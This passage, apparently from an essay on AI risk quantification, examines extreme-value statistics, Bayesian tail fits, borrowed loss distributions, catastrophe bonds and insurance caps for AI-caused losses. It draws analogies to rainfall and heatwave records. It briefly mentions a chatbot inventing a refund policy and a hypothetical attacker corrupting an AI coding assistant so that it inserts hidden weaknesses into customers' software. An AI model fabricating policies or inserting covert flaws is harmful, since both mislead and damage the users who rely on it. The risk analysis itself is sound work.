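Coles and Pericchi excluded the 1999 rainfall from the fit, but they chose the model knowing that it had to account for that rainfall. Sisson and colleagues checked the most questionable choice, the number of seasons, by estimating it from the data. They found an 87% probability that there were two, and the return period hardly changed.

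They also applied the approach to a rainfall series from Puerto Rico that contained no comparable disaster. The Bayesian model put the 100-year daily rainfall at 416 mm, compared with 232 mm for the Gumbel model. They admit that it is easy for statisticians to recommend the higher figure because they don't have to pay for the larger drains. Records of extremes can also be incomplete. In the original storm, the first day's rain broke the gauge, so nobody measured the next day's rain.

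### The Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021

In late June 2021, temperatures in the northwestern United States and western Canada broke all-time records by several degrees Celsius. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) estimates several hundred to more than a thousand excess deaths.

The standard fit made the 2021 heatwave strictly impossible at many weather stations, rather than almost impossible like the event in Venezuela. Fits to summer maximum temperatures usually have a negative xi, which implies an upper limit, and the heatwave exceeded it. In *Explaining the unexplainable*, Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023) fitted four models to data from 438 American stations between 1950 and 2020, then compared the estimated limits with 2021 temperatures.

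| Model | Stations where 2021 exceeded the estimated limit |
|---|---|
| Each station alone, with a greenhouse-gas trend | 38% |
| Also El Niño, drought and urbanisation | 28% |
| Also parameters that vary smoothly across the region | 10.3% |
| Also heatwaves that hit many stations at once | 3.4% |

Even the simplest model allowed for climate change, so climate change alone did not explain the failure. Using data from neighbouring stations to estimate each station's tail brought the largest improvement. At the remaining 3.4% of stations, the observed temperature still lay within the 95% interval for the limit.

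However, raising the limit above an event only makes the event possible. A model can put the limit half a degree higher and still give the event an extremely low probability. Zhang and colleagues, too, designed their model after the heatwave had happened, aiming to make it easier to explain.

Stationary high pressure, sinking air and clear skies are common in heatwaves. In this one, unusually, condensation in a band of moist air over the Pacific had also heated the air before it sank and warmed further. *Extremes on Rewind* puts more weight on the exceptional strength of the familiar conditions. If that is right, the tail was badly estimated. But if the preheating was decisive, earlier summers may have held little information about a heatwave like this one.

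In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022) dealt with the limit by adding the 2021 temperatures to the fit, and concluded that the event would have been virtually impossible without human-caused climate change. But Zhang and colleagues cite tests in which adding 2021 made the fit significantly worse at many stations, as one would expect if that year's heat came from a different distribution. Zeder notes that when an extreme event prompts an analysis, its estimated probability depends on whether the analyst includes it. A study of AI jumps prompted by a startling benchmark result has the same problem.

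### Whether AI data can support the remedies

Defenders of EVT can fairly attribute much of the damage in both cases to careless use. Coles and Pericchi blame naive methods for "a false sense of security". But the better methods all require information beyond the original series, some of which AI forecasters have.

Bayesian intervals need only a prior and whatever data exist, which is less than the other methods need. For the eight largest steps in the ECI, the estimated chance that a step above 2 points reaches 20 is about 1 in 150 if uncertainty in alpha is ignored. Averaging over that uncertainty raises the chance to about 1 in 50 with a prior uniform in the logarithm of alpha, or 1 in 80 with a prior uniform in alpha. This correction is large enough to be worth making, but with only eight observations, the first of these two ordinary priors still gives a chance more than 50% higher than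 the second.

Covariates are measured causes, such as greenhouse gases or drought, that let the tail shift over time. Each must be recorded for as long as the extremes themselves, and a forecast also requires its future values. For AI capability, the obvious covariate is training compute, but Costa found that few systems have both a public compute estimate and a METR time horizon. For incidents, the obvious one is how much the systems are used, which companies rarely publish in enough detail. Companies have the figures to fill both gaps.

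Pooling helped most in the heatwave study, and Erdil and Sevilla have already pooled hundreds of AI benchmarks. The method assumes that the series have similar tails, and the analyst must allow for shocks that affect many of them at once. A new model can raise scores on dozens of benchmarks on the same day. If the shocks on 40 benchmarks have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is no more precise than the average of two independent series. Pooling can therefore improve an estimate of the typical tail across benchmarks while revealing little about the next industry-wide jump. There is less severity data to pool because the incident databases do not measure harm in a common unit.

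Physical models simulate the missing mechanism directly. Weather forecasters predicted the 2021 temperatures well several days ahead, although many of them were impossible according to the station statistics. The models did less well over longer horizons. In one set of climate simulations that Zhang and colleagues describe, heat as far from normal as that of 2021 occurred only about once in 100,000 years.

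A weather model can simulate unprecedented heat because the laws of physics still hold at those temperatures. No comparable theory predicts which abilities a larger AI model will have. Testers can run a finished AI model thousands of times, which meteorologists can't do with the real atmosphere, but testers still lack a model of how a bad answer leads to deaths or lost money.

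## Estimating or bounding losses without a loss record

Insurers can't wait for a loss record, because many of them already cover AI unintentionally. Most business policies predate the technology and do not exclude it. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in such "silent" coverage, which nobody has priced. To price it, an insurer has to borrow a loss distribution from elsewhere or derive one from theory. Otherwise, it can limit what it will pay or let investors set the price.

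### Borrowed distributions

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, starts from a similar process that does not use AI and has a known distribution. Perrier then adds a small probability, epsilon, of an extreme failure:

P(T > t) = (1 − epsilon) × P(ordinary result > t) + epsilon × P(failure > t)

The failures follow a heavy-tailed distribution such as the GPD. Perrier's example is an invented delivery business that runs once a day. People take 10 time units on average to pick goods in the warehouse. A robot takes 8, but has a 2% chance of a failure whose length follows a power law.

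Perrier suggests that experts choose epsilon and xi by judgement and revise them as data arrive, but does not test how much the choice matters. A simple version of the picking stage shows that it matters a lot. Let sigma be 10 and let failures start at 30 units, a time that the robot's ordinary work exceeds only about once in two million runs. The table gives the time exceeded once in 10,000 runs, which is about 36 units for people picking by hand.

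| Chance of failure (epsilon) | xi = 0.2 | xi = 0.5 | xi = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 89 | 151 | 520 |
| 2% | 124 | 293 | 2,020 |
| 5% | 153 | 457 | 5,020 |

Whether the robot saves time on average can depend on the choice of xi. With a 2% chance of failure, the robot takes 8.8 units on average if xi is 0.5. Its average exceeds the human's 10 units once xi passes about 0.87, and is infinite when xi is 1.

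New data would correct epsilon much sooner than xi. With daily runs, a 2% chance of failure means about seven failures a year, so a few years of records would give a fair estimate of epsilon. Estimating a xi of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 225 failures, or 31 years of records.

Without data, errors in an assumed tail can also go unnoticed. Perrier gives the AI that forecasts demand a 2% chance of an "extreme" error, with an average size of 3.7%. Its ordinary errors average about 8%, so the "extreme" errors are usually smaller than the ordinary ones.

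Perrier simulated the whole business, linking its stages in two ways. One used a copula, a formula that makes high values at different stages tend to occur together. Under full automation, the level that 5% of runs exceed then fell from 43 to 31, but the average beyond that level rose from 50 to 63. The other used a Markov chain, in which each stage moves at random between working and failed states. Full automation then raised both figures, the first from 91 to 167. Perrier assumed in both cases that AI brings rare, severe failures, so the simulations are not evidence that it does.

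*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses borrowed data more cautiously. It checks the scale of its assumed losses against outside loss records but does not infer from them how often AI agents will fail. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) concludes that, for failures that hit many customers at once, analogues such as cloud outages are the only available basis for estimating how strongly extreme losses are correlated. Outages are a reasonable guide to losses from a model that stops working, but a poor one to losses from a model that keeps working and gives bad advice for months.

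### Deriving the tail from a threshold

Perrier's *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) tries to derive the tail of the loss distribution from a mechanism. In its model, the state of an AI system depends on one control parameter, which fluctuates at random. Below a critical value, the system stays safe and causes no loss. Above it, the system jumps to a new state, and the loss grows with that state's distance from the safe one.

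Since a loss requires a crossing, the chance of a crossing is an upper bound on the chance of a loss of any size. The chance of a loss larger than y falls towards zero as y grows, while the chance of a crossing stays the same, so Perrier's theorem that the two are effectively equal for very large losses can't be right in general.

Perrier also concludes that losses have a power-law tail, but this depends on how losses change once the parameter passes its critical value. In the paper's working example, the new state moves away from the old one as the square root of the overshoot (how far the parameter is past the critical value). Losses are then smallest just after a crossing, and a huge loss requires a huge overshoot. The proof assumes the opposite, that losses become infinite as the parameter approaches the critical value from above. The table starts from the assumption that one crossing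 in 100 causes a loss above $1 billion.

| How the loss depends on the overshoot | Distribution of the overshoot | Crossings with a loss above $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to its square root | Exponential | 1 in 10^200 |
| Proportional to its square root | Power law, alpha = 2 | 1 in 1 million |
| Inversely proportional to its square root | Any smooth distribution that includes values near zero | 1 in 10,000 |

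In the square-root case, losses follow a power law only if the parameter does, so the model still leaves the parameter's tail to be explained. If every crossing led to a state of roughly the same severity, losses would have no heavy tail.

To use the model, an analyst would need to know what the parameter is, its critical value, how it fluctuates and how losses grow beyond that value. Perrier offers no data but mentions computing power, a system's "agenticness" and the strength of attacks as possible parameters. Testers could vary the strength of attacks on an AI system to find the point where its safeguards fail. Measuring how losses grow would require cases where the parameter actually crossed its critical value, or a realistic simulation of the consequences. A more practical use of the model is to monitor such a parameter and keep it well below the critical value, which does not require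 fitting the tail of the loss distribution.

### Caps that need no probability

In August 2026 Gen Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), argued that nobody can estimate probabilities for much of the AI and cyber tail. A bet on drawing an amber marble from an urn has a fair price if the urn is known to hold one amber marble and 19 blue ones, but not if nobody knows the mixture. Gen Re treats the failure of an AI model that many businesses depend on as the second kind of bet, and recommends limiting the loss by contract.

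Its example is an insurer with 10,000 cyber policies. Each costs $15,000 a year on average and pays up to $2 million. Ordinary incidents produce about 200 claims a year averaging $250,000, or $50 million in total, against $150 million in premiums. The insurer can price ordinary incidents from its own records.

Suppose 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and an attacker corrupts it so that it inserts a hidden weakness into their software. The insurer can't estimate the chance of this, but it can calculate the most it would pay. A sub-limit, a lower maximum payout for one type of loss, reduces that amount.

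| Policies affected | Maximum per policy | Maximum total | Share of yearly premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | $2 million | $8 billion | 5,333% |
| All 10,000 | $100,000 | $1 billion | 667% |
| 4,000 | $100,000 | $400 million | 267% |

The middle row applies when the insurer doesn't know which customers share a supplier. In the last row, ordinary claims add 33% of premiums and bring the total to 300%, which is roughly where many cyber reinsurance contracts stop paying.

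The arithmetic is sound, but it bounds the insurer's loss and not the harm. If each of the 4,000 customers lost $2 million, they would bear $7.6 billion of the $8 billion total. Gen Re, as a reinsurer, benefits when insurers write such limits. The insurer still needs a probability to price the remaining $400 million. The expected yearly cost per affected policy is $1,000 if the yearly chance of such an event is 1 in 100, and $10,000, or two thirds of the average premium, if it is 1 in 10.

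A cap also holds only if courts read the contract as the insurer does. Before COVID-19, many insurers believed their business interruption policies excluded pandemics, and courts ruled against them, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025).

### When pooling stops working

Insurers normally rely on many separate losses averaging out. Trout, who works for a company specialising in AI insurance, and colleagues warn that this could fail for AI agents. They estimate that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, but argue that the largest losses are growing. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company sued Google over false statements it alleged Google's AI search feature had made, claiming they had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

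A few prominent cases are weak evidence that the tail is getting heavier. By the same estimate, the number of incidents quadrupled in those two years, which would raise the largest loss even if the tail had not changed. A plaintiff's claim is also not a measured loss. Trout and colleagues conclude only that losses could become heavy-tailed if people make little effort to control the worst risks.

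The warning does have a clear mathematical basis. When independent losses follow a power law, an extreme total from n policies is about n^(1/alpha) times the equally rare loss from one. Pooling n policies therefore multiplies the capital an insurer needs per policy by about n^(1/alpha − 1). With 100 policies, pooling cuts that capital to a tenth if alpha is 2 and doesn't reduce it if alpha is 1. If alpha is 0.7, one of the estimates for data breaches, each policy needs about seven times as much capital as it would alone.

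Policy limits remove this problem, because no single claim can exceed the limit, but they don't remove correlation. An insurer with 4,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $100,000 claim, expects to pay $4 million a year whether or not the claims are correlated. If the claims are independent, its yearly payments exceed $6 million less than once in 500 years. If all the claims come from one shared failure, it has a 1% chance each year of paying $400 million and otherwise pays nothing.

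Trout and colleagues say that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so shared failures are a realistic concern. They expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes costing up to about $50 billion and almost none for larger ones, for which governments would have to provide most of the capacity.

### What exclusions reveal

Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that US state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed such exclusions in 2026, and a standard exclusion for generative AI took effect in January. But a filing doesn't always lead to an exclusion. AIG obtained the option but said it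 had no plans to use it.

These decisions show that insurers don't know how to price AI, not that they believe a catastrophe is likely. CSIS emphasises that insurers often can't see which models a customer uses or how well the customer controls them. Such an insurer may refuse cover even if the average risk is low, because the customers most eager to buy may be the riskiest.

CSIS also points to the range of past losses, from 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It attributes these losses to one kind of failure, in which a system confidently produces false content. But the copyright case concerned the use of authors' work, and another CSIS example is a $25 million fraud in which criminals used a deepfake. Because the losses come from different risks, their wide range does not show that any one risk has a heavy tail.

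### Catastrophe bonds as a source of prices

A catastrophe bond lets investors act as insurers. They put money into a fund and collect yearly payments from the insured company, but lose some or all of their investment if a specified disaster happens. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes such bonds for AI developers. Reti runs a startup that measures AI risk.

The yearly payment is the expected loss plus a multiple of it that compensates investors for uncertainty. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% of the fund and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a payment of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million.

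The 2% is an assumption, but the price of an actual bond would contain information about what investors believe. To recover their estimate of the expected loss, a forecaster has to guess the multiple. A payment of 12% implies an expected loss of 4% if the multiple is 2, and 1.7% if it is 6. This range is narrow compared with those from tail fits, but it reflects only disagreement about the multiple. Investors have no loss record either, so they could all be wrong. An AI disaster would probably also hurt technology shares, and investors would want extra payment for a bond that loses money when their shares fall. A forecaster who overlooked this would overestimate the risk.

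One bond gives little information about severity, because investors lose the same money whether the disaster costs slightly more than the trigger or a thousand times more. Several bonds with different triggers would be more useful. If their prices implied a 2% yearly chance of losses above $1 billion and 0.5% above $10 billion, a power law through those points would have an alpha of 0.6. Even several bonds would give little information about a disaster so large that investors doubted anyone would be left to settle the contract.

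The trigger is also hard to define. Court judgments can establish that AI caused a loss, but they take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of a certain amount of resources, allows faster payment but may not correspond to real harm. Basing the trigger on an industry-wide total avoids disputes over which company was responsible, but it weakens each developer's incentive to be careful.

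Reti and Weil suggest that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, this would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers had assumed. It could equally mean that investors disliked the trigger or had better uses for their money. Even in the established market for cyber risk, nobody had issued a catastrophe bond in the usual form for large investors in 2026 by 7 September. Evans (2026), in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, attributes this to wider conditions in the insurance market.

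### A rough number or none

The best argument for rough numbers comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study calculated from insurers' premiums that they were allowing for one serious reactor accident every 400 reactor-years. The latest government-commissioned report had estimated one every 20,000. Accident data later showed that the insurers had been closer, even though they had very few accidents to work from, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recounts. Premiums usually include a margin for costs and uncertainty, so the insurers' private estimate of the accident rate may have been lower.

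Insurers did much worse with terrorism. Before September 2001 they generally included it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks of 11 September then caused $32.5 billion in insured losses. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic and coped fairly well, but business interruption insurers had not planned for one and did badly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that insurers can price dangers they have recognised, even with poor data, but not dangers they have never considered.

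If so, the list of possible disasters needs as much work as the probabilities. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) say the central limitation of current AI risk analysis is the inability to draw up that list. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group estimate the likelihood and damage of each.

Every year the US Treasury describes a hypothetical terrorist attack and requires insurers to estimate what they would lose. The 2026 scenario combines a plane crash into data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) call for a similar exercise for AI and note that the whole terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million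 a year. They accept that an AI catastrophe could spread further than the attacks in these scenarios.

In the exercise, insurers estimate how much a given event would cost, not how likely it is. They can do this from their knowledge of buildings, contracts and customers, without any record of similar attacks. The estimates would not give the tail of the loss distribution, because a handful of chosen scenarios is not a sample from any distribution.

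Gen Re objects to rough probabilities because a model will produce a figure whether or not there is any basis for it. Once the figure is in a contract or regulation, people can forget the assumptions behind it. Those who benefit from a lower figure also have a reason to adjust those assumptions, as banks had with their models of operational losses.

That objection is strongest when a decision requires one exact figure, such as a premium or a capital requirement. Many decisions need only a comparison with a break-even point. If a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would prevent a $5 billion loss, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of that loss is above 1 in 500. An estimate between 1 in 20 and 1 in 200 is very rough, but it is enough to justify the safeguard because the whole range is above 1 in 500. If the estimate is between 1 in 50 and 1 in 5,000, the safeguard may or may not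 be worth its cost, and averaging the two ends into a single number would only hide that uncertainty.
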